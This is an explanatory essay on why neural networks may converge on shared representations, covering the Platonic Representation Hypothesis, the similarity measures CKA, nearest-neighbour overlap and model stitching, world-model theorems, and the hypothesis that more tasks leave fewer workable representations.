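# Task generality, model capacity and simplicity bias as causes of shared representations in neural networks

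## What it means for networks to share a representation, and three proposed reasons why they might

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. It is made of layers, each of which takes a list of numbers from the previous one, combines them using adjustable numbers called weights, and passes on a new list. Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step, over many examples, until the loss (a score of how wrong the outputs are) is low. Engineers choose the layers, the data and the loss, but not what the numbers in the middle layers stand for, so two networks that start from different random weights, or seeds, could in principle end up with entirely different internals.

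Since at least 2015, researchers have reported that different neural networks often end up with similar representations, even when they differ in random seed, architecture, training data or the kind of input they take. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) gathered these reports, added new experiments and argued that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things; the shadows correspond to the training data. The paper also proposed three causes: solving more tasks leaves fewer workable representations, larger models can more easily reach the best representation, and training favours simple solutions and so repeatedly leads to the same one. Researchers have not settled which of these causes, if any, contribute to the similarity, partly because "similar"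 can mean several things.

### Function, representation and weights

The representation of an input is the vector of activations that a network assigns to it at a given layer, with one number for each unit in that layer. It is one of three things that two networks might have in common:

- **The function.** Both networks give the same output for the same input, whatever happens in between.
- **The representation.** At some layer, both networks lay out the inputs in the same way, so that the inputs close together in one are close together in the other.
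- **The weights.** The adjustable numbers themselves match.

Two networks can compute the same function with different weights and different representations. Swapping two units in a middle layer of a trained network, along with all their connections, changes the weights but not the function, and the representation contains the same activations in a different order. Doubling one unit's activation and halving its outgoing weights also preserves the output, but stretches the representation along one axis. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) describe the general case in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Multiplying a layer's activations by any invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by its inverse leaves the output unchanged.

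Two networks can compute the same function without sharing a representation, as the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) also notes. But if they give different outputs for the same input, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference.

Weights are the hardest of the three to compare, because networks with different architectures have no matching weights. For networks with the same architecture, Huh and colleagues cite evidence that training often ends in the same region of weight space, apart from differences in the order of the units. This helps explain why engineers can sometimes merge two trained models into one. Their hypothesis and the three causes are about representations rather than weights.

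### Measuring similarity

Most measures of similarity between two representations compare their kernels. A representation's kernel is a table of the similarities between all pairs of inputs. For *n* inputs, the entry in row *i*, column *j* is the inner product of the network's vectors for inputs *i* and *j* (the sum of the products of matching coordinates). Comparing the vectors themselves number by number doesn't work, because units come in no particular order and one network may have ten times as many as the other. Kernels avoid this problem because a layer with 500 units and a layer with 5,000 both yield an *n*-by-*n* table. They also allow comparison across kinds of data. If a vision model processes *n* photographs and a language model processes their *n* captions, the entries in the two tables still correspond. Much of the literature calls the similarity between kernels "alignment",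 which in AI safety research means whether a system's aims match those of people.

**Centered kernel alignment**, or CKA, is the measure that Kornblith and colleagues brought to this problem. Take two kernels *K* and *L*, and centre each table: subtract from every entry the average of its row and the average of its column, then add back the average of the whole table. With $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ for the centred tables,

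$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}\,\tilde L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}^{2}}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\tilde L_{ij}^{2}}}$$

The numerator multiplies the two centred tables entry by entry and sums the products. Apart from a constant that cancels, this sum is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, a measure of statistical dependence. The denominator rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) interprets CKA as the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables.

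CKA ignores rotation and uniform scaling but responds to stretching along single axes, even though such a stretch can leave the network's output unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues had two reasons for this choice. First, a measure that ignores every invertible linear map cannot distinguish between any two full-rank representations with at least as many units as there are examples, which makes it useless for wide layers. Second, networks trained from different seeds have similar large directions of variation, so the relative size of directions carries information that a measure should keep.

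Two networks can have a high CKA score even if training has not made them more similar. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models and found an average CKA of 0.612 among trained models and 0.864 among models with random weights. The untrained models had learned nothing, so their similarity must come from their shared architecture and input text. Interpreting a CKA score therefore requires comparing it with an untrained baseline.

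**The mutual nearest-neighbour score** is more forgiving. For each input, list its *k* nearest neighbours in the first representation and its *k* nearest in the second, and count how many appear on both lists. The score is the average share:

$$m=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

where $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ are the two lists for input *i*. Here is a case small enough to check by hand, with five photographs, *k* = 2, and two networks whose representations are single numbers, so that each photograph is a point on a line.

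| Photograph | Position in A | Position in B | Two nearest in A | Two nearest in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 3 | dog, wolf | wolf, dog | 2 of 2 |
| dog | 1 | 0 | cat, wolf | wolf, cat | 2 of 2 |
| wolf | 3 | 1 | dog, cat | dog, cat | 2 of 2 |
| truck | 7 | 8 | car, wolf | car, cat | 1 of 2 |
| car | 9 | 7 | truck, wolf | truck, cat | 1 of 2 |

The score is (1 + 1 + 1 + ½ + ½) / 5 = 0.8. Both networks keep animals apart from vehicles, and the score rewards that. It takes no notice of the fact that the cat sits nearest to the dog in A and nearest to the wolf in B, because order within a list does not count. With *k* = 1 it does matter, and the same two networks score only 0.6. With *k* = 4 every list contains every other photograph and the score is 1 whatever the networks do. (Linear CKA for this pair is about 0.69.)

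Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that two unrelated representations score *k*/(*n* − 1) on average by chance. With five photographs and *k* = 2, that is 0.5, so 0.8 is less impressive than it looks. With 1,024 inputs and *k* = 10, the setting in most of the published work, the average chance score is just under 0.01.

**Model stitching** tests whether one network can use another's representation. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method in 2015, and Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak developed it in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021). A small trained map, usually linear, connects the frozen early layers of network B to the frozen late layers of network A. The stitching penalty is the loss of this hybrid minus the loss of the original A. A penalty near zero means that A's late layers can use the representation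 from B's early layers. The map has to be simple, or it would learn the task by itself. As a check, Bansal and colleagues stitched in the early layers of an untrained network, and the penalty was high, especially when they stitched at later layers.

Stitching and CKA can disagree badly. Bansal and colleagues compared two image classifiers of the same architecture, one trained on labelled pictures and one that had learned its features without labels. CKA between them ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, but the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 percentage points of error. They also stitched pairs of networks trained identically except for the random seed, and found almost no penalty at any layer even though the networks' weights differed. One reason stitching and CKA disagree is that stitching ignores features the task does not need. Adding a thousand units of pure noise to a layer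 lowers CKA, but a stitching map discards them.

In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that for small image networks, a stitch could reach high accuracy even when it fed a late layer of one network into a much earlier position in another. They suspect that the stitch had found a representation that happened to work, different from the one the receiving layers normally get. A small loss of accuracy from stitching is therefore good evidence that two representations carry the same usable information, but weaker evidence that they have the same geometry.

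The three measures respond to different changes, roughly as follows.

| Change to one representation | CKA | Mutual nearest-neighbour score | Stitching with a linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder or rotate the units | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Scale everything by one factor | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Add the same vector to every input | no effect | none if based on distances; some if based on angles | none if the map has a constant term |
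| Stretch some directions more than others | changes | changes if the neighbours change | no effect |
| Rearrange inputs that are far apart | changes | no effect while the neighbours stay the same | changes only if the task suffers |

The entry for uneven stretching and neighbours closely parallels a result in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026), which shows by counterexample that such stretching can change two related measures based on the order of distances.

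### What Huh and colleagues observed

Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and saw only a very weak trend, even between models that handle the same kind of data. They switched to the neighbour score, arguing that CKA is too strict because two models may not need to agree on exactly how similar an orange is to Bill Gates. The argument is reasonable, but it means the best-known evidence for convergence comes from a measure chosen after another had shown only a weak trend.

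Their first experiment used 78 vision models. Seventeen were vision transformers, from tiny to giant, trained in several ways. Twelve were ResNet-50s, an older design, one of them with random weights. The other 49 were smaller ResNet-18s, each trained on a different set of real or synthetic images. The team tested every model on 19 classification tasks by fitting a linear classifier to its representation, and counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best score any of the 78 achieved. They then grouped the models by how many tasks they solved and measured similarity within each group, using 1,000 photographs of places and *k* = 10. Models that solved more tasks had more similar representations, while the representations of the weak models varied widely.

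The second experiment compared vision models with language models. The team took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, gave the pictures to the vision models and the captions to the language models, and took the highest similarity score over all pairs of layers. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its representation of the captions resembled the vision models' representation of the pictures, and the relationship was nearly linear. This result was striking because the language models had learned from text alone.

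But the scores reached only 0.16 out of 1. At that score, of the ten captions nearest to a given caption, between one and two on average belong to pictures that are among the ten nearest to that caption's own picture. This is about sixteen times the chance rate but still far from a shared representation, as Huh and colleagues acknowledged. They left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference between the representations.

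Later work has filled in some of the answer:

- **Better captions raise the score.** Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, got above 0.3 with newer models and careful human-written captions. Pairs of models of the same kind (two vision models, or two language models) reach about 0.5, so 0.3 is substantial, though well short of what one could hope for.
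- **The agreement is coarse.** Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept *k* at 10 and enlarged the pool of candidate neighbours from 1,024 to 15 million. The score fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of the same kind stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. With more candidates, a vision model can find a car in the same pose and a language model can find a caption about the same make of car. Each is a good neighbour, and they are different neighbours. When *k* grew in step with the pool, the score held steady.
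- **The trend with capability is disputed.** On the original Wikipedia captions, Koepke and colleagues found that language models stronger than those of 2024 no longer followed the old line when ranked by tests of reasoning and knowledge. Herbst and colleagues recovered a clear trend across 21 language models with the better captions (a correlation of 0.66 with a general knowledge test), and it survived when they cut the captions to a tenth of their length. They too used 1,024 pairs and *k* = 10, however, so their result concerns the coarse agreement that nobody disputes.

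Researchers also disagree about which measures show convergence. Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance, including the tendency of wider networks to score higher on CKA by accident, and found that the trend in neighbour agreement remained while the trend in CKA mostly disappeared. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are near each other and on little else. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself may have removed the CKA trend because of how it treats the maximum over layers, so convergence in the full geometry remains an open question. They also order the criteria by strictness, with the claim of a common representation at the top and neighbour overlap near the bottom.

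These results don't directly show what causes networks to share representations. Huh and colleagues compared finished models that other people had built. The 78 vision models differ in size, architecture, training method and data, and those that solve many tasks probably also trained on more and better pictures. The stronger language models tend to be larger and to have trained on more text. A correlation across such models is consistent with almost any explanation. The vision experiment also counted the tasks a model could solve after training, which measures competence, rather than the number of tasks it had trained on.

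### The training formula and the three hypotheses

To say where convergence might come from, Huh and colleagues start from the usual description of training:

$$f^{*}=\underset{f\in\mathcal{F}}{\arg\min}\;\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{dataset}}\big[\mathcal{L}(f,x)\big]+\mathcal{R}(f)$$

The trained model $f^{*}$ is the candidate $f$ that makes the sum on the right smallest. The candidates come from the function class $\mathcal{F}$, the set of all input-output functions the architecture can compute. The first term is the expected loss, the average of the training objective $\mathcal{L}$ over the dataset. The second, $\mathcal{R}(f)$, is regularization, a penalty that favours some candidates over others even when they fit the data equally well. Regularization can be explicit, such as weight decay, which penalises large weights, or implicit, a tendency of the network and its training method that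 nobody specified. Each proposed cause acts on a different part of the formula.

**The task-generality hypothesis** concerns the expected loss, which depends on the dataset and the objective. Each example and each task adds a constraint that a candidate must satisfy. Huh and colleagues call this the multitask scaling hypothesis. They state that there are "fewer representations that are competent for *N* tasks" than for a smaller number of tasks, *M*, so "we should expect fewer possible solutions" as models become more general and solve more tasks at once.

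**The capacity hypothesis**, which concerns the function class, states that "Bigger models are more likely to converge to a shared representation than smaller models." It assumes that a globally optimal representation exists for the standard training objectives. A small function class may not contain that representation, in which case two small models learn different substitutes. A larger class is more likely to contain it or something close to it. Better optimization, which is the arg min in the formula, should also make convergence more likely.

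**The simplicity-bias hypothesis** concerns the regularization term, both implicit and explicit. Its premises are that deep networks "are biased toward finding simple fits to the data" and that this bias is stronger in bigger models. If so, models should converge on a smaller space of solutions as they grow.

The third hypothesis is meant to address a difficulty that follows from the distinction between function and representation. Read literally, the formula selects a function. Even if it had a single best answer and every large model found it, those models could still compute it in different ways internally. Huh and colleagues raise this problem, asking what would stop a model with a billion parameters from learning an overly complicated representation unlike any other model's, and they offer simplicity bias as one key factor.

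The capacity and simplicity-bias hypotheses both predict that larger models will be more alike. The capacity hypothesis attributes this to the solutions large models can reach, and the simplicity-bias hypothesis to their tendency to learn the simpler of the many solutions that fit the data. The task-generality hypothesis does not depend on model size. It predicts that two models of the same size should become more alike as their training covers more tasks.

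## The argument that competent models must represent the world alike

The three hypotheses trace convergence to the tasks, the size of the model or a preference for simple fits. A more general argument holds that competence alone is enough. There is only one world to be right about, so models that are right about it should end up alike. In numbered steps:

1. Success on a demanding range of tasks requires a model to track certain facts about the world.
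2. Those facts fix a structure, such as which situations are alike and which events lead to which, and a model that tracks the facts must lay out its inputs according to that structure.
3. So all models that succeed on those tasks share a representation.

Premise 1 is about the information a model holds, and premise 2 is about how the model stores it. Recent theorems strongly support premise 1, but premise 2 is much harder to defend.

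### The Anna Karenina scenario

Bansal and colleagues called this conclusion the *Anna Karenina* scenario, in which all successful networks learn roughly the same internal representations. The name refers to the opening of Tolstoy's novel, where happy families are all alike and each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. In their contrasting "snowflakes" scenario, networks perform equally well but have incompatible internal representations because their seeds, architectures or objectives differ. Huh and colleagues later took up the *Anna Karenina* idea and added that successful models share a statistical model of reality.

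Stitching can test two predictions of this scenario. First, joining the early layers of one successful network to the late layers of another should reduce performance only slightly, however differently the two were trained. Second, replacing a worse network's early layers with those of a better one should improve it, since both have learned versions of the same representation.

Networks that differ only in random seed meet the first prediction. Bansal and colleagues tested six architectures on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and found that stitching such networks together raised the error by at most about 3 percentage points. The architectures included narrow, wide and very deep ResNets and a vision transformer. In the convolutional networks, the stitching layer could recombine the channels at each position in the picture but could not mix positions. Pairs trained on entirely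 separate sets of pictures gave similar results.

They then compared ResNet-50s trained with different objectives on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. One network had learned from labels. Three others had learned their features without labels, using SimCLR, SwAV and DINO, and labels were used only to fit a linear classifier on top. SimCLR's accuracy was 68.8%, and the other three networks reached about 75%. The team could stitch the label-free networks to the labelled one at every layer, with a penalty of up to 5 points. This is the paper's best evidence for the Anna Karenina scenario, because learning to name the object in a photograph is quite a different objective from learning features without labels.

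The team trained some networks only to tell animals from objects, and others on labels of which 10%, 50% or 100% were random. The first half of each network's layers worked as well in a standard network as the standard network's own layers, except when all the labels were random. Label quality affected the later layers more.

The second prediction also held up. Early layers trained on 25,000 pictures improved a network trained on 10,000. This wasn't guaranteed, because the network with more data might have come to rely on features, such as a furry ear, that the weaker network's late layers couldn't use. Wider networks improved narrower ones in the same way, but not the reverse. CKA suggested much less similarity, falling as low as 0 between networks trained on 5,000 and 25,000 pictures.

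All these networks classified pictures, and most of the pairs shared an architecture. The networks used to compare objectives were also trained on the same photographs. So the experiments can't separate the effect of competence from the effects of architecture and data, though they do show that networks trained on different objectives can be compatible.

### Theorems that capable agents carry a world model

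Experiments on particular networks also can't establish that success *requires* a model to hold certain facts; that takes a theorem. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem, which people often cite as proof that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the theorem proves much less, because it counts a deterministic policy (an agent's rule for choosing actions) as a model even if the policy takes the same action in every state. Newer theorems show what an agent must know, given how well it performs.

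Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that must keep making good decisions as conditions change. Their environment is a set of variables connected by cause and effect. The agent observes some of them and makes a decision, and a utility function scores the result. Conditions change through interventions, each of which sets or shifts a variable without regard to the others, and through random mixtures of interventions. The theorem has four main assumptions:

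- The agent knows which change has occurred.
- Its decision does not affect the variables that determine utility.
- No single policy is best under all conditions.
- The agent does well under every mixture of interventions, on any of the environment's variables.

The last condition is by far the most demanding. If all four hold and the agent always chooses optimally, then in almost all environments its policies determine the causal model of everything that influences utility, meaning which variables cause which and with what probabilities. If the agent falls slightly short of the optimum, the errors in the recovered probabilities are proportional to the shortfall, and the recovered model may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a good causal model is enough to find good policies under such changes.

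The main step of the proof is to find the mixture at which the agent changes its decision. For example, suppose it rains with unknown probability *p*, and an agent scores a point for carrying an umbrella when it rains or leaving it at home when it doesn't. An experimenter prevents rain with probability *q* and otherwise leaves the weather alone, so the chance of rain is (1 − *q*)*p*. The best decision changes when this chance equals one half. If the agent stops carrying the umbrella at *q* = 0.375, then *p* must be 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. The experimenter can find out whether clouds affect rain by repeating the procedure while also making the sky cloudy, and then clear.

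The second assumption rules out robots, game players and anything else whose actions change its surroundings. Richens and colleagues cover these agents in the 2025 paper. Their environment has a finite number of states. The agent sees the current state in full, can get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions to choose from, and the rules don't change over time. Here a world model means an estimate of the transition probabilities, each of which is the chance *p* that some action *a* in some state *s* leads to some state *s′*. The agent receives goals that consist of up to *n* sub-goals in order, possibly with alternatives ("fix the machine, or find an engineer"). On every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. The theorem states that the agent's policy then determines an estimate $\hat p$ of each *p*, with

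$$|\hat p-p|\le\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition that happens half the time and an agent that always acts optimally, the error is at most 0.1 when *n* is 51 and at most 0.01 when *n* is 5,001. But Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent pursues only immediate outcomes, even an optimal policy reveals nothing about the transition probabilities.

This proof also relies on a switch in the agent's choice. The experimenter has the agent repeatedly return to state *s* and take action *a*, for *n* attempts in total. Before starting, the agent must commit to one of two targets, either that at most *r* attempts will lead to *s′* or that more than *r* will. As *r* rises, a competent agent switches from "more than *r*" to "at most *r*" near the median number of attempts that lead to *s′*. If the agent switches at about 70 out of 100, its choice implies a transition probability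 near 0.7.

Richens and colleagues tried a version of this procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

If two agents meet the bound in the same environment, the models recovered from them can differ by at most twice the error. This strongly supports premise 1, although which facts an agent must track depends on what it can do. The bound allows large relative errors for rare transitions, so two capable agents may disagree about unusual events. Richens and colleagues also point out that adapting to new conditions requires some causal knowledge that pursuing new goals does not. *World model* is also a loose term. *An Introduction to World Models for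 Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that different models may represent different parts of the world, at different levels of abstraction, depending on what is useful. These theorems give no reason to expect agents to share goals, because the experimenter supplies the goals or the utility function.

### When two memories must match

Both theorems show how to recover the world model from an agent's choices, but neither establishes what happens inside the agent. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) gets closer to representations by considering agents that see only part of the world and so have to rely on memory, an internal state that summarises their past observations and actions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the 2025 theorem in a similar direction. In Nayebi's setup, each test names a sequence of actions and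 a possible outcome, and the agent bets on whether the outcome will occur. The agent's regret is the share of the best achievable success rate that it loses through bad bets, averaged over tests and histories.

Suppose an outcome has a 75% chance after one history and a 25% chance after another, and the agent's memory is the same after both. The agent must then bet the same way in both cases, and whichever way it bets, it wins on average a third less often than it could have. An agent with low regret can therefore have the same memory for only a few such pairs of histories.

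An agent that puts an outcome at 60% and one that puts it at 90% both bet that it will happen. Nayebi proves that even perfect bets of this simple kind do not, in general, reveal the probabilities. We can estimate them by offering the agent a choice between the outcome and lotteries with known odds. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05.

Nayebi's Corollary 5 is the result closest to the Anna Karenina argument. Give each history a profile, which lists for every test whether the right answer is a confident yes, a confident no or too close to call. The corollary assumes that:

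- the regret of both agents, on the same tests, approaches zero;
- both memories are minimal, meaning that neither distinguishes histories with the same profile;
- for any two histories with different profiles, some of the tests have confident and opposite answers.

Under these conditions, an invertible map relates the two agents' memories, so either agent's memory state can be worked out from the other's. Minimality means that the profile determines the memory state. Low regret and the third assumption mean that the memory state also determines the profile, since an agent that gave two profiles the same memory state would lose bets. Both memories therefore group histories in exactly the same way and differ only in how they label the groups.

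The argument relies heavily on the assumption of minimality. Without it, each memory must still keep the distinctions that the tests require, but it can add any others, and different memories can add different ones. A large network has room for many such additions. Nayebi also stresses that no theorem can guarantee that an agent will distinguish states that its goals never test.

### The same information in a different geometry

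Even with minimality, two representations related by an invertible map can be far from similar as measured by CKA or the neighbour score. For example, two robots might each need to remember whether a door is open and whether their own battery is full, and each might store both facts as a single number.

| Situation | Robot A's memory | Robot B's memory |
|---|---|---|
| Door open, battery full | 0 | 0 |
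| Door open, battery low | 1 | 5 |
| Door shut, battery full | 5 | 1 |
| Door shut, battery low | 6 | 6 |

Both robots can answer any question about the door and the battery, and a table with four entries translates between their representations. But A groups situations by the door, while B groups them by the battery. Their mutual nearest-neighbour score with *k* = 1 is 0, below the chance value of one third, and their linear CKA is about 0.15. A linear stitching map can't translate A's numbers into B's, because it would have to send 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 while leaving 0 and 6 unchanged.

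With more situations, the map can become far more complicated. Twenty situations have about 2.4 quintillion possible relabellings, and most of them have no description much shorter than the full table. Encryption is also invertible, but an encrypted photograph is not laid out like the original.

The gap is wider for theorems that use only the agent's policy. Richens and colleagues reconstruct the transition probabilities from an agent's choices under many different goals, whereas a representation is the vector that a network assigns to one input at one layer. They assume nothing about architecture, so their theorem would apply to a vast lookup table from histories and goals to actions as well as to a planner. The table and the planner would hold the same information about the environment but might have nothing else in common internally.

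Premise 2 therefore does not follow from premise 1. A defender can reply that neural networks can't use just any code. Each layer can do only a simple operation on the output of the one before, so information is useless in a form that later layers can't use. This reply is good and has some support. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, argue that the map is linear for minimal networks with two common kinds of unit, and Bansal and colleagues found that simple stitching layers were enough for the networks they trained. But the reply relies on how networks compute and train, so if trained networks are more alike than the world-model theorems require, something besides competence has made them so.

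### Whether weak models are alike too

The argument implies only that successful models will represent the world alike, so weak models can serve as a control. If weak models resemble one another just as much, the similarity among successful ones is no evidence that success produced it.

The evidence is mixed. Huh and colleagues found that their weaker vision models had varied representations, and concluded that "each weak model is weak in its own way". This fits the Anna Karenina scenario, including Tolstoy's claim that every unhappy family is unhappy in its own way.

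Other results suggest that weak models have much in common with one another and with strong models. Bansal and colleagues found that the first few layers of an untrained network had only a low penalty, and CKA also rated them as similar to a trained network's. Training on half-random labels also did little harm to the early layers. The untrained language models in *Convergence Without Understanding* had a higher average CKA than the trained ones. Bansal and colleagues also cite earlier work in which image classifiers trained with and without labels made similar errors.

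These findings are compatible if much of the similarity in early layers comes from the architecture and the inputs, which weak and strong models can share. In that case, similar early layers are poor evidence for the Anna Karenina argument. Later layers are a better test because an untrained network stitches badly there and the labels matter more.

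## The case that more tasks leave fewer workable representations

The task-generality hypothesis comes from neuroscience. Image classifiers trained only on labelled photographs can predict the activity of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex, up to a linear map. To explain this, Cao and Yamins (2024) argue in *Explanatory models in neuroscience, Part 2* that recognising objects in natural scenes is so hard that few mechanisms can do it, so evolution and engineers arrived at similar ones independently.

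Cao and Yamins propose the contravariance principle, which says that the harder a task is, the smaller and less spread out its set of solutions. Task A counts as harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. In a thought experiment, they compare sorting photographs into a thousand classes with telling two geometric shapes apart on a plain grey background. So many networks could tell the shapes apart that we have little reason to expect any two of them to work alike. They therefore advise neuroscientists to model hard, natural tasks from the start, rather than simplified versions.

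By this definition, doing two tasks is at least as hard as doing either one alone, so Huh and colleagues extend their argument about hard tasks to many tasks. They add that a single training objective can contain many tasks. Predicting the next word of any text on the internet takes some grammar, geography and arithmetic, so a language model counts as trained on many tasks even though it has a single loss.

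Only part of the principle is a tautology, though Cao and Yamins describe it as one. If every solution to A also solves B, then the solutions to A are a subset of the solutions to B, and adding a task can never enlarge the set. But adding a task may not shrink the set either. For example, a network that can name a dog's breed can already tell whether a picture shows a dog, so adding the easier task rules nothing out. A smaller set is also not necessarily less spread out, and the spread is what matters for similarity.

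### Counting the freedom that tasks leave

A linear example makes the hypothesis precise, though it is only an illustration and not a model of real networks. Suppose each input is a list of *D* = 10 numbers, and a representation consists of *d* = 4 weighted sums of them. Each task requires one particular weighted sum of the inputs. A later layer can compute that sum linearly only if it is a linear combination of the four in the representation. Geometrically, the representation defines a four-dimensional subspace of the ten-dimensional input space, and each task corresponds to a direction that this subspace must contain.

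With *N* independent tasks, the tasks fix *N* of the *d* directions. Each of the other *d* − *N* can still tilt towards any of the *D* − *d* directions that the representation leaves out. The number of ways in which the representation can vary is therefore

$$(d-N)(D-d)$$

Having fewer degrees of freedom does not by itself make two representations alike, so it helps to calculate their overlap as well. The overlap is 0 if the two spaces are at right angles and 1 if they are the same. If two networks solve the same *N* tasks and fill their spare directions at random, their average overlap is

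$$\frac{1}{d}\left[N+\frac{(d-N)^2}{D-N}\right]$$

The table gives both quantities for a representation of width 4 and for one of width 8.

| Independent tasks | Freedom, width 4 | Average overlap, width 4 | Freedom, width 8 | Average overlap, width 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.40 | 16 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 18 | 0.50 | 14 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.63 | 12 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.79 | 10 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 8 | 0.83 |

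At width 4, the hypothesis holds fully. Each task removes six degrees of freedom, so four tasks leave only one possible space of directions. At width 8, the same four tasks leave eight degrees of freedom and hardly change how much two representations overlap. The overlap is large even without the tasks, because any two eight-dimensional subspaces of a ten-dimensional space share at least six dimensions.

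Extra width therefore restores some of the freedom that tasks remove. This complicates the hypothesis, because the models that perform the most tasks also tend to be the widest. With inputs of 100 numbers, going from two tasks at width 4 to four tasks at width 8 raises the freedom from 192 to 368. Cao and Yamins note that shrinking a network is another way to constrain it, and they expect their approach to work best with networks just large enough for the task. The capacity hypothesis instead favours larger networks.

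The count also omits how a representation mixes and scales the directions it contains. A linear representation of width 4 has 40 weights, which give 24 degrees of freedom for the choice of directions and 16 for mixing and scaling them. Tasks of this kind don't limit those 16, since a later layer can undo the mixing. CKA ignores seven of them (six for rotation and one for overall scale) but changes with the other nine, so two networks can have different kernels even when the count gives zero freedom.

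### Fewer solutions can be further apart

In the linear example, the average overlap rises with every task, but adding constraints does not always make networks more alike. Suppose each solution is a point on a line from 0 to 1. If an easy task allows every point, and networks land anywhere with equal probability, two networks are 1/3 apart on average. If a second task rules out every point except the two ends, and half the networks land on each, two networks are equally likely to be at the same point or a full unit apart, so their average distance is 1/2. The second task reduces the solutions from infinitely many to two, yet makes the networks less alike on average.

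Similarly, people crossing a field from one gate to another can take any path until someone plants a wide hedge across the middle. Then they have to pass well to the left or well to the right. Adding a constraint can't increase the *largest* distance between two solutions, but it can increase the average distance by removing the solutions in between.

*Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026), a paper on how the nervous system controls movement, raises the same objection. In biology, degeneracy means that different structures can do the same job. The paper argues that a few very different solutions are more degenerate than many nearly identical ones, so the number of solutions alone doesn't show how degenerate a system is. It also gives a reason to expect the opposite of contravariance, because a demanding movement draws on the whole circuit, which could leave more ways of combining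 its parts. The paper proposes testing this by removing parameters from a model of movement and seeing whether the most or the least degenerate behaviours disappear.

The task-generality hypothesis needs a further premise, that real tasks leave solutions close together instead of in distant clusters. It also needs to assume that training on easy tasks reaches a wide range of the possible solutions. If training reached only a small part of that range, networks would already be alike on easy tasks, and adding tasks would make them only slightly more alike. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) found that similarity did rise with the number of tasks in networks trained on one, two or three tasks.

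### From an affine match to matching units

Yamins and Nayebi try to replace the informal principle with theorems. Their main results cover networks in which each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and adds constants (an affine step), then applies the same simple nonlinear function to each unit separately. Common choices for this function are ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and softplus, a smooth version of ReLU.

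They define two kinds of match between networks A and B at a layer, comparing the values just before the nonlinear step:

- In an *affine match*, one affine map turns A's values into B's for every input, without losing information. B's units may be any mixture of A's.
- In a *unit-by-unit match*, each unit in A has its own counterpart in B. The order may differ, and with ReLU so may the scale of each unit.

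A hard task can force two networks with an affine match to match unit by unit, which looks like a much stricter requirement. Suppose network A has two units with values *x* and *y*, while network B has two units with values *x* + *y* and *x* − *y*. These networks have an affine match. If both then apply ReLU, a weighted sum of A's outputs can bend only where one of A's units switches on or off, at *x* = 0 or *y* = 0, while a weighted sum of B's outputs can bend only at *x* = −*y* or *x* = *y*. No affine map can move a bend from one line to another, so if the next layers use these units, they can't have an affine match. Two networks with an affine match both before and after the nonlinear step must therefore match unit by unit.

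This argument applies only to units that the network "uses". A ReLU unit counts as used if its pre-activation is positive for some inputs and negative for others, and the next layer gives it nonzero weight. A unit whose pre-activation never crosses zero either always outputs zero or acts as an affine function, so folding it into the neighbouring layers would not change the function the network computes.

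Yamins and Nayebi can then give task difficulty a number. For a given architecture, layer and level of loss, *m* is the smallest number of used units in that layer with which any network can reach that loss. If networks A and B have an affine match at two adjacent layers, and A's layer has *d* units, then

$$\text{share of A's units with a counterpart in B}\;\ge\;\frac{m}{d}$$

If a task needs at least 60 used units and the layer has 100, at least 60% of the units must match. With 600 units, the guaranteed share drops to 10%, although the true share may be higher. Widening the layer weakens the guarantee, much as it restored freedom in the linear example.

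The bound supports the task-generality hypothesis without relying on the size of the solution set. A network that solves two tasks also solves each one, so solving both takes at least as many units as solving either alone. Adding tasks therefore never lowers *m*, the number of units needed, and when *m* rises, so does the guaranteed share of matching units. But the theorem assumes that the two networks already match at two layers, up to an affine map, so it explains why this loose similarity becomes strict without explaining why it exists.

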